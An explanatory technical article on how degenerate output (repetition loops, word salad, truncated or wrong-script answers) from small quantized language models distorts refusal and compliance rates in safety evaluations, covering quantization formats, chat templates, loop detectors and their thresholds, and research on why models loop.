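# Degenerate Output as a Confound in Safety Evaluations of Small Quantized Language Models

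## Small quantized models and how their safety is tested

A small language model generates text and is compact enough to run on a laptop or a phone. People commonly run such models as quantized copies, in which each weight (one of the model's billions of numbers) takes about 4 bits of storage instead of 16. To test a copy's safety, researchers send it harmful requests and count how often it refuses. This method works only if the answers are readable, but small quantized models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit, emit a stray fragment, or produce incoherent strings of words. Answers that fail as text, whatever their content, are called degenerate. A test with only two labels, safe and unsafe, still assigns one of them to each degenerate answer.

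Suppose a researcher sends the same 100 harmful requests to a small model with and without a new safety method. Without the method, all 100 answers are coherent, and the model refuses 80 requests and carries out 20. With the method, 30 of the answers are loops of repeated text. The model refuses 56 of the other 70 requests and carries out 14, which is again 80% and 20%. The method has not changed how often the model refuses when its answer is coherent, but the reported score depends on how the researcher counts the loops.

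| Scoring of the 30 loops | Arm A, safe | Arm B, safe | Apparent effect of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, because they contain nothing harmful | 80% | 86% | 6 points safer |
| Unsafe, because they do not refuse | 80% | 56% | 24 points less safe |
| Left out | 80% | 80% | none |

Leaving out the loops gives the right answer here only because they are spread evenly in this example across requests the model would refuse and requests it would carry out.

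The loops are a confound, which loosely means a difference between the two arms, other than the one being compared, that also affects the result. Ferrara (2026) encountered a confound of this kind in *QuantiBias*, a benchmark in which a model continues an article that opens with a stereotype and two language models judge whether the continuation endorses it. Some heavily compressed builds merely repeated the opening. Before Ferrara added a rule for these echoes, one judge, Claude, had labelled 134 of them as endorsements, while the other, Gemini, had labelled none that way.

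### Why researchers use small builds

There is no agreed size limit for a small model. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports published upper bounds of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters (weights). Hardware sets a tighter limit in practice. A laptop or phone currently runs a model of a few billion parameters, according to *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The same paper gives the usual reasons for accepting that limit. A local model costs nothing per token, while a frontier model's cloud service charges $50 per million output tokens. The local model also works offline and sends no data to a third party, which matters for clinical records and legal files.

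Researchers use small quantized models partly because comparing safety methods takes many arms and many prompts, and a small model needs little compute to run each one. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a very small model trained on one graphics processor, adds that a lower compute barrier lets more people take part and audit experiments locally. A downloaded model is also a fixed file, so someone can repeat a test on the same weights a year later. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which describes a university policy assistant built on a 3-billion-parameter model, contrasts this with cloud models, whose providers replace and withdraw versions.

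People talk to the compressed copy, but developers usually evaluate the 16-bit original. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) argued that an evaluation holds only for the version of the model that evaluators ran, and that they should therefore state its precision.

Quantized copies come from registry operators and volunteers, often with no recorded check that they work. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested all 305 eligible builds in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven builds, all low-bit copies of models with at most four billion parameters, each solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision builds of the same models worked. The seven streamed text at normal speed without crashing or refusing, and one repeated the word "program" until it reached the length limit. A researcher who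 collects answers by script and looks only at the final rate could miss these failures.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program that runs the model picks a token, appends it, and repeats the step on the longer text. Generation stops when the program picks the end-of-sequence token or the text reaches the researcher's length limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the end-of-sequence token among the special tokens, which are reserved vocabulary entries.

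Decoding is the rule for making the pick. Its main setting is the temperature, T, which divides the scores before the conversion. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at temperature T = 1, the leading token's probability rises to about 66% at T = 0.5 and falls to about 42% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, its probability approaches 100%, so temperature 0 means always choosing the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Researchers like greedy decoding because the same build, prompt and program should give the same text again. At higher temperatures the program samples tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one draw and compliance on the next. For this benchmark, Ferrara sampled five answers per prompt at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95, which restricts the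 draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

### Quantization and its formats

Quantization rounds the weights. In a simple 4-bit scheme, which Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes for llama.cpp (the open-source engine on which Ollama runs), the software cuts the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block a scale and an offset. It then replaces every weight by a whole-number code from 0 to 15, so that

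restored weight = scale × code + offset.

Suppose the weights in a block run from −0.30 to 0.45. With 4-bit codes, fifteen steps must cover a range of 0.75, so the scale is 0.05 and the offset is −0.30. A weight of 0.113 gets code 8 and comes back as 0.10. Rounding moves no weight in the block by more than half a step, or 0.025. A single outlier raises that limit for every weight in the block, because it stretches the range and widens the steps. A lower bit width also widens the steps. With 3 bits there are only eight codes, and the step in the same block grows from 0.05 to about 0.11. Kurt gives the rule of thumb that each extra bit cuts the variance of the rounding error by a factor of about four.

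"4-bit" builds store more than 4 bits per weight because they also store the scales and offsets. If the scale and offset take 16 bits each, a block of 32 weights needs 128 + 32 = 160 bits, or 5.0 bits per weight. A block of 64 needs 4.5 bits per weight.

Three names recur in the safety literature.

- GGUF is llama.cpp's file format, and most GGUF builds use its "k-quants", which group weights into super-blocks of 256 with separate scales for the smaller blocks inside. In the label Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal bit width, K the family, and M ("medium") a particular mix in which some parts of the model get more bits than others.
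- AWQ, activation-aware weight quantization, runs sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most to its computations and rescales them so that they lose less in rounding.
- GPTQ also uses sample text. It rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the ones still to come to make up for the error so far.

AWQ and GPTQ builds came to 4.50 bits per weight in the tests of Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*. For the k-quants, the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists measured values for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

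| Format | Bits per weight | File size (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| F16 (the original) | 16.00 | 14.96 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.14 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.33 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 |

A build's label only loosely indicates how much the model was compressed. The "3-bit" builds in Ferrara's benchmark stored 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight, so a study that groups builds by name may compare models compressed to quite different degrees. The label also doesn't show whether the maker used sample text to calibrate the build. GGUF builds can be calibrated this way, through a file called an importance matrix, but builds made with and without one carry the same name.

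### The system prompt and the chat template

Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, and that a conversation is one such sequence with markers in it. Instructions are part of this sequence because the model has no separate channel for them. Each message has a role. The system prompt, usually placed at the start, contains instructions for how the model should act, while user messages contain requests and assistant messages contain the model's replies. The chat template turns these messages into one string, with control tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends. The string normally ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

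The five instruction-tuned models in *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) each use a different chat template to mark turns, and a model given the wrong markers can produce degenerate output. Patodiya found two community builds of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B that came with no template, so Ollama used a generic one. In a 15-task screen, 28 of their 30 answers ran on into invented chat turns. With the right template and the same weights, one build solved 98 of 164 tasks instead of 16, and the other solved 101 instead of 18.

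Some templates also insert text the researcher didn't write. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the template for the Dream-7B models adds a default system message, "You are a helpful assistant", while the template for the LLaDA-8B models adds none. An arm described as having no system prompt may therefore have one, and researchers can only be sure by checking the final string.

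### From prompts to a rate

In a safety run, researchers choose a set of prompts, generate the model's answers, have a judge label them, and compute a rate from the labels. In one typical run, Kaya gave Llama-3.2-3B 400 jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusal. The model answered in its default chat template, using greedy decoding and a cap of 128 tokens. A larger language model then read each request and reply and labelled the reply as complying, partly complying, not complying, or incoherent. Full and partial compliance both counted as fulfilment, and the 16-bit original fulfilled 45.0% of the prompts.

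That figure is a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge says the model carried out. Other papers call it the attack success rate. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. On harmless requests, the refusal rate measures over-refusal, and many studies measure it on XSTest, a set that includes 250 safe prompts that sound alarming. On harmful requests, the two rates add up to 100% only if every answer either refuses or complies. Degenerate answers do neither, so it matters which rate a paper reports. Kaya's scheme counts an incoherent answer in the total but not as fulfilment, so the answer lowers the compliance rate just as a refusal would.

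The cheapest judge is a keyword rule, which searches the answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot". A safety classifier, such as Llama Guard 3, is trained to label text safe or unsafe. A general language model with written instructions can apply finer labels, as can people, who cost much more. A keyword rule measures refusal, Llama Guard measures harmful content, and Kaya's main judge measures whether the reply did what was asked. A keyword rule therefore labels a loop "not refused" if it contains no refusal phrase, and a classifier may well label it "safe" if it contains nothing dangerous. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which covers 51 combinations of model and format, used both a language-model judge and a keyword rule, and flagged every combination where their refusal rates differed by 20 points or more.

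Some studies give broken text a separate label. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists labeled answers from versions of Llama-3.1-8B as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or error. "Error" meant gibberish or repeated text, which the raters were to disregard. They applied it to 0.69% of answers from the 16-bit original and 6.28% of answers from a 2-bit version.

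Labeling invalid answers separately can change how a safety result is interpreted. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports safe, unsafe and invalid answers separately. On one set of English jailbreak prompts, full-precision Gemma-7B gave 6.9% unsafe answers. A version quantized with SmoothQuant gave none, which would look like a perfect score on its own. It gave no safe answers either, because 99.8% of its output was invalid.

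### The methods under comparison

Researchers use such runs to compare ways of making a small model safer. The common methods change the prompt, the weights or the activations, and any of these changes could degrade the model's text as well as alter the values it expresses.

- Written principles in the prompt: the researcher puts rules of conduct into the system prompt and leaves the weights alone.
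- Supervised fine-tuning: further training on example requests paired with the answers that the model should give.
- Preference training: training on judgements of which answer is better, either through a learned reward (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or directly on pairs of answers (direct preference optimization).
- Model merging: averaging or otherwise combining the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one model.
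- Steering of activations: adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it writes, to push it towards refusal or some other behaviour.

Kharinaev and colleagues also tested a copy of Llama-3.1-8B from which the internal directions associated with refusal had been removed. The share of answers that raters called safe fell from 90.59% to 58.67%. The share they labeled as errors rose from 0.69% to 1.53%, which is far too small an increase to explain the 32-point drop in safe answers.

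## What counts as degenerate output and how it is detected

The linguists who rated Llama-3.1-8B for Kharinaev and colleagues recognised gibberish and repeated text by reading it. A study with tens of thousands of answers needs a program to do this. Programs often classify the same text differently, partly because output can degenerate in quite different ways and a rule written for one kind of degeneration tends to miss the others.

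### How an answer breaks

In the simplest loops, the model repeats a single token, a phrase or a sentence. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from an early language model under greedy decoding. One continuation began as a list of languages and then repeated "Portuguese" to the end. Another repeated "We're going to crash". A third repeated a sentence structure with different details, so that a basketball player "was named" to a team on one date after another.

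Long lists can fail in a similar way. When asked to list the 88 constellations, Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, got most of the first 47 right, then filled the other 41 places with "Volans" while still numbering them correctly. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, call this a soft loop, as opposed to a tight loop, which repeats the same tokens exactly.

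A model can also repeat the same reasoning in different words. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, describe an attempt by OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to solve a competition problem about divisibility. The model made a mistake, identified a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times. A program that compares strings may miss this kind of loop.

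Word salad is text whose words or word pieces don't form sentences. It is usually called "gibberish", but papers define that term differently. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), gibberish means largely uninterpretable English, and repetition alone does not count. The judge prompt in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) lists repeated phrases as one form of gibberish. Gibberish rates from different papers may therefore measure different things.

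Other degenerate answers are very short. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions, where the correct output is one letter. Some of these models then answered safety questions with a single character too. An answer can also be empty, if the model generates the end-of-sequence token first. Other answers are in an unrequested script, such as Chinese characters in reply to an English question.

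One odd token does not make an answer degenerate. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes seemingly random tokens, including a Canadian syllabics character, that interrupt a model's reasoning. The reasoning then mostly continues as if the token were not there.

### What is not degenerate

A refusal is readable text that declines the request. A poor answer may be generic, off topic or false, but a reader can still tell what it means. Some cases are borderline. When Lazaridis and colleagues raised the repetition penalty, a setting that makes already used tokens less likely, they got "I cannot help with thus", which is clumsy but still a refusal.

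A truncated answer is cut off by the length limit. How strongly truncation indicates degeneration depends on that limit. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026), three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters could write up to 4,096 tokens. In the test data, 1,001 of the 1,024 labeled answers that hit the limit were degenerate, so hitting it was almost enough to identify an answer as degenerate. With a limit of 128 tokens, as in Kaya's jailbreak run, many good answers would also be cut off.

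Degenerate output is different from model collapse, which is the loss of variety and accuracy that builds up when developers train successive models on text that earlier models generated. A model can get stuck in a loop without having been trained this way. The terms are easy to confuse because some authors also use "collapse" for a breakdown within one conversation.

### Rules that count repeats

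An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, count the 3-grams in an answer and compute the share that repeat an earlier one:

R = (total − unique) / total.

They mark the answer as incoherent if R exceeds 30%. Welleck and colleagues had used the same formula with 4-grams and found that it averaged 0.6% in human text and 44% in their model's greedy continuations.

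In this example answer, words stand in for tokens: "I can help with that. The first step is the first step is the first step is the first step is the first step is". The answer has 25 words and therefore 23 3-grams. Five of these start before the loop, and the loop contains four different ones ("the first step", "first step is", "step is the", "is the first"). With nine unique 3-grams in total, R = (23 − 9)/23, or 61%, and the rule flags the answer.

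Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* instead requires a section to repeat at least four times, over at least 60 characters. This rule also flags the example, where "the first step is" occurs five times in a row and covers 89 characters. If the answer had stopped after three copies, the repeated text would cover only 53 characters and the rule would not flag it, although R would still be 40%.

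Pipis and colleagues set a much stricter condition for reasoning models, whose answers can run to thousands of tokens. The same 30-gram must appear at least 20 times. A four-token loop meets this condition only after 30 + 19 × 4 = 106 tokens. In a 128-token answer, the rule can only detect loops whose repeated unit is at most five tokens long. For ordinary chat models, they lowered the count to 10, which raises that maximum to ten tokens. It is worth calculating this limit before using a borrowed detector on short safety answers.

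Lazaridis and colleagues check the end of the answer, because a loop that never stops must still be running there. Their detector reports a tight loop if a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens repeats verbatim at least three times at the end. It reports a soft loop if four consecutive lines are identical, ignoring list numbers, case and spacing. Leaving the numbers in can hide a loop. In "48. Volans; 49. Volans; 50. Volans", every run of three words and numbers contains a new number, so a 3-gram count that includes the numbers finds no repetition.

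A low share of distinct words is another sign of degenerate output. *LoopGuard* (2026), which detects loops during generation, uses a threshold of 20% distinct tokens. It also uses a compression ratio of 0.12 as a second threshold, since repetitive text compresses well. The example above has 9 distinct words out of 25, or 36%, and would fall below 20% only at the eleventh copy of the phrase. A fixed threshold on distinct tokens is also more likely to flag good writing as answers get longer, because even good writing reuses common words.

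### Three hard cases

The table shows the results of applying four of these rules to the short loop and three harder answers. These results hold if the span rule requires back-to-back copies, and if the 400 coherent words in the third answer repeat no 3-gram and include about 200 different words.

| Answer | 3-gram share over 30% | Span repeated 4 times over 60 characters | A 30-gram 20 times | Under 20% distinct words |
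|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 25-word loop | flagged (61%) | flagged | passes | passes (36%) |
| "I cannot help with that request", fifty times | flagged (98%) | flagged | flagged | flagged (2%) |
| 400 coherent words of harmful instructions, then 100 words of a four-word loop | passes (19%) | flagged | passes | passes (about 40%) |
| "The emergency number in France is 112", then the same line for nine other countries | flagged (50%) | passes | passes | passes (23%) |

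All four rules flag the repeated refusal, and a keyword rule would also count it as a refusal. Both labels are correct because the answer is degenerate and also declines the request, so researchers lose information if they allow only one label per answer. How much repetition counts as degenerate is partly subjective. The annotation examples in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) flag a text for giving the same disclaimer twice, but not "I I I just couldn't remember", which they treat as human hesitation.

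Mistakes matter most when the answer contains harmful instructions. If a model writes 400 useful words and then starts looping, a person can read the instructions and ignore the rest, so a researcher who discards the answer as broken misses a real act of compliance. Pipis and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where Phi-4-reasoning often solved a problem, presented the solution, and then got stuck announcing that it would produce the answer in plain text. De Negri and colleagues record the onset, meaning the first token of the first loop, which could allow a safety judge to read only the text before it.

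The list of emergency numbers is a false alarm. Its 3-gram share is well over the cutoff because every line uses the same sentence frame, but each line names a new country. De Negri and colleagues gave their judge a good test for such cases, which is whether the answer would lose anything the task needs if every occurrence except the first were removed. They also exempt repetition that the user requested, unless the model goes well past the requested number of copies.

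### Fragments, wrong scripts and perplexity

Counting repeats does not detect single-letter answers or word salad. A minimum length catches empty answers and stray characters, though it would also catch a legitimate "No". For wrong scripts, a program can compute the share of letters that belong to the expected writing system, with some allowance for names and quotations. The ZAYA1 report's heuristic checks individual tokens, combining a mask for rare tokens with a test for log-probabilities at least 2 nats below uniform. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would be a probability below about 1.4 in a million. The test uses the model's own probabilities, so researchers have to save them during the run.

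Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the scoring model gives token i the probability pᵢ, the perplexity of N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A text in which every token had a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored answers with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and treated high perplexity as a sign of incoherence. This works for word salad because almost every next word is hard to predict. They also found the single-character answers by reading the output of models whose answers had high perplexity.

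Loops lower perplexity. Suppose a model writes a 20-token sentence and then four exact copies. The scoring model might assign each token a probability of 5% the first time and 98% in each copy, because the earlier text is in its context. The perplexity of the whole answer is then about 1.9, far lower than that of ordinary prose. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports a perplexity of 12.38 for human text and 1.50 for greedy text, while text from unrestricted sampling had a higher perplexity than human text. These scores came from the same model that generated the machine text. A different model would give different numbers, but it can also copy from earlier text. The paper argues that good text should have a perplexity close to that of human writing. A detector based on perplexity should therefore flag unusually low values as well as high ones.

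### Language models as coherence judges

A language model with written instructions can in principle recognise every kind of failure, including answers that keep repeating the same ideas. In *Time-Anchored Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the judge gives two independent labels, one for incoherence and one for loops. It may answer "null" when it can't tell a breakdown from valid technical content, and it must not flag an answer merely because it is cut off. The *Subliminal Behavioral Transfer* study asks GPT-4.1 a single yes-or-no question about gibberish and uses a separate prompt for safety.

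Other judges give a score. In the speech study, Gemini rates each minute from 1 to 5 for fluency and coherence. Silence gets a 1, so it lowers the average instead of being left out. Studies of misaligned models often use such a score as a coherence filter, which removes answers below some threshold before a safety rate is computed.

### Thresholds and human checks

Any of these cuts can change the result considerably. Pipis and colleagues ran reasoning models on competition mathematics with greedy decoding and counted loops under several definitions:

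| Model | 10-gram, 10 times | 10-gram, 20 times | 10-gram, 40 times | 30-gram, 20 times | 30-gram, 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 89% | 80% | 77% | 76% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64% | 47% | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 84% | 59% | 38% | 30% | 27% |
| QwQ-32B | 49% | 16% | 6% | 4% | 3% |

OpenThinker3-1.5B loops more often than QwQ-32B under every definition tested, but the size of the gap varies. The smaller model loops 1.7 times as often under the loosest definition and 7.5 times as often under the paper's own, which requires a 30-gram to appear 20 times. When the researchers read answers that only the loosest definition had flagged, nearly all were false positives, such as a solution that kept reusing one algebraic expression.

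Lazaridis and colleagues checked their detector by having reviewers label 81 outputs without seeing its results. The reviewers found repetition in 44. The detector flagged 41 outputs, including 5 false alarms, and missed 8 that were repetitive. Liquid AI's detector flagged only 27 of the same 81 outputs, with 1 false alarm and 18 misses. Twelve of those misses were lists that ended up repeating one entry. The sample deliberately included many detected loops, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary answers. The reviewers' initial labels matched on 69 of the 81 outputs, and a third judgment settled the rest.

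Judges seem to do better, though the evidence is weaker. De Negri and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5, and human reviewers confirmed 1,000 of its 1,017 verdicts of degeneration. Most of the 17 errors were lists or searches that were still making progress. But the reviewers could see the judge's verdict and reasons, which may have swayed them, and only one person read each answer. The team also treated every answer that ended by itself as healthy without reading it. To find missed failures, someone has to read a sample of unflagged answers too, preferably from each arm, since a detector may make more mistakes on one arm's writing style than on the other's.

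### The degeneration rate

The degeneration rate is the share of answers in one arm that a stated detector marks as degenerate. Few papers report it next to their main result. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) does so for small models that transcribe scanned pages. It counts an output as degenerate only if the output reaches the token limit and contains repeated spans. This rule avoids flagging long but healthy transcriptions, but it also misses word salad and any loop that ends by itself.

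Their results show why neither the transcription score nor the degeneration rate can substitute for the other. A light form of fine-tuning raised gemma-3-4b-it's transcription score from 0.214 to 0.354, but also its degeneration rate from 34% to 52%. Unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a mediocre score of 0.549 but degenerated on only 0.6% of pages, so most of its errors were of another kind.

Rates also differ between model families. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports degenerate text in 6.8% of all generations, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. In a safety test, Agnihotri and colleagues report a rate for each build of Qwen3-1.7B on 450 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. By the 3-gram rule, 3% of the 16-bit original's answers were incoherent, compared with 42% for a 4-bit build.

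## Why language models fall into repetition loops

Quantization cannot be the only cause of loops, because the original 16-bit models also loop. Researchers have studied the problem since at least 2018, and *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) still describes verbatim looping as a well-documented failure of language models. An explanation has to cover why a model starts repeating itself and why it doesn't stop.

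### Early explanations

In one influential paper, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman and colleagues attributed repetition to decoding. They observed that the probability of the next word varies a great deal in human writing, so a program that always looks for the most probable text produces text unlike human writing, and it is usually dull and repetitive. They recommended sampling with the top-p restriction described earlier.

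Welleck and colleagues found far more repetition in greedy continuations than in human text and argued that the model's probabilities themselves are wrong. When they gave the model human-written text, its top choice for the next word had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the word the human writer used. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a model with perfect probabilities would rank common words first more often than people use them. Stronger evidence is that changing the training objective reduced repetition under the same greedy decoding. The standard objective rewards a model for giving the correct next token a high probability, but it depends little on which token ranks first and never scores a whole passage.

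Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured what happens once a repetition has begun. People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row; the rate in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is 0.02%. The team took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times in a model's context, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. In the second copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the first, even in the random strings. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. They rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which is the kind greedy decoding produces.

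Because of this self-reinforcement, sampling is much better at preventing a loop than at ending one. Suppose a model has just finished a ten-token sentence, and each token of a repeat would have a probability of 50%, more than any alternative. Greedy decoding would always repeat the sentence, while sampling would repeat it with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If earlier repeats had raised each token's probability to 99%, sampling would repeat the sentence about 90% of the time.

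Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, traced repetition to the training text. They sorted the text in each of five collections by its share of repeated word pairs, divided each collection into six parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training text.

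To test whether this link was causal, the team trained models on full datasets but hid many of the repeated words from attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier tokens to predict the next one. On Wikitext-103, the share of repeated word pairs in greedy output fell from 47% to 10%. Hiding an equal number of random words lowered it only to 38%. Hiding repeated words also made the model worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity from 22 to 28. Some copying helps prediction, because an article about generals will probably mention generals again.

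Li and colleagues also suggested that chat models loop less than models without chat training because their fine-tuning data is less repetitive. Llama-2-7B repeated 48% of its word pairs before any fine-tuning. It repeated 15% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, and 54% after fine-tuning on more repetitive instruction data built from Wikipedia text.

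### How a learning error becomes a loop

Severe looping returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Pipis and colleagues traced these loops to errors in learning. Their explanation is clearest for distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on text from a larger "teacher".

At some point in a solution, the teacher's text may either take the next step or restate a known fact. Restating is easy to learn because it only requires copying. The correct next step differs from problem to problem, and a small student may be unable to tell which step belongs to which problem. The paper's Proposition 3.1 describes the extreme case. There are n kinds of context, all equally common, and each has its own correct "hard" action. In every context the teacher takes the easy action with probability p and the correct hard action with probability 1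 − p. The student cannot tell the contexts apart, so it must use one set of probabilities for all of them: q₀ for the easy action and q₁ to qₙ for the hard ones. Training minimizes the average loss

L = −p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ ln qᵢ,

where the probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, the ratios p/q₀ and (1 − p)/(n qᵢ) are all equal, and the sum condition makes them equal to 1. The solution is therefore

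q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

The student learns how often each action occurs overall. Suppose the teacher takes the easy action with probability p = 0.2 and the correct hard action the other 80% of the time, so greedy decoding from the teacher's probabilities would always make progress. If the student cannot tell n = 10 hard actions apart, it gives the easy action a probability of 0.2 and each hard action 0.08. The easy action now ranks first, although the student has not overestimated its probability. With p = 0.2, this happens whenever the student confuses more than four hard actions.

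A single restatement wastes only a sentence, but it starts a loop if it leads back to the same decision with the same probabilities, because greedy decoding then selects the easy action every time. Sampling eventually escapes the loop, but slowly. If every wrong step also leads back to the same decision, the student needs 1/0.08 = 12.5 attempts on average to find the correct step, compared with 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a student that had learned the teacher's probabilities exactly.

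This argument assumes that the probabilities depend only on the current decision, whereas a real model also processes everything it has written so far. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained a small model, with about 85 million parameters, on a maze-like task. Five paths led away from a junction and only one reached the goal. At each step the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. A student that cannot identify the right path should give each one 0.7/5 = 0.14, less than the 0.3 for jumping back. Under greedy decoding, the trained model did shuttle between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5% of cases, although a random guess would succeed in 20%. With shorter paths, the model learned the right turn and the loops disappeared. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which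 the team fixed an error in how it had padded the training data and retrained the models.)

Sampling helped here but did not correct the learning error. In a variant whose training walks also included wrong paths, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 tokens, while a perfect learner would have needed 25.

Loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. In another version of the maze, the training walks took one of the five paths at random and returned to the start after each dead end. The trained model's probabilities were only slightly off, for example 25% instead of 20% for one path. But the most likely path stayed the same in 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Greedy decoding therefore kept entering the same dead end and reached the goal in 44% of cases. Sampling raised this to about 99%, with walks about as short as the teacher's. The repeated dead ends under greedy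 decoding resemble the mistake OpenThinker3-1.5B kept making in the divisibility problem described earlier.

Self-reinforcement also appeared in the maze. The team replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that only looped. The resulting model behaved normally at first, but after it had looped a few times, its probability of looping again rose towards 100%. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6 to 34. Very little repetitive training text may therefore be enough to make loops hard to leave.

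### Model size, distillation and difficulty

Pipis and colleagues measured how often real models loop on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens, and applied their 30-gram rule.

With greedy decoding, as in the earlier table, larger Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped less, from 76% of answers at 1.5 billion parameters to 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly could not loop much more often than the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest and 13% of its answers to the 20 easiest.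 On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, smaller models again looped more than larger ones, and students more than their teachers.

A problem about sorting letters into pairs provides the clearest link between the theory and a real model. OpenThinker3-1.5B, the student, kept restating how to form a word from two letters. The team cut its answer just before the final loop and had both the student and the teacher continue from there with greedy decoding. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's five did. The team then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, and GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's. In the divisibility problem, however, the teacher also looped every time when it continued from a late point in the student's answer. The text was already full of repeated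 reasoning by then, which may have been enough to make the teacher loop too.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, disagree with Pipis and colleagues about whether model size and distillation are related to looping. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 arithmetic and logic tasks that tend to cause loops, and found no significant correlation between looping and either factor. The table compares five models that appear in both studies. The first column gives Pipis and colleagues' AIME results, and the other two give Duan and colleagues' results with a decoding configuration they call balanced.

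| Model | AIME 2024 and 2025, greedy | AIME 2025, balanced | LoopBench, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 7% | 62% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 7% | 50% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 10% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 3% | 41% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 0% | 30% |

The two teams defined loops differently, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the same models loop often on one set of contest problems, rarely on a similar set, and often again on LoopBench. The decoding setting and the task seem to affect looping at least as much as the model does.

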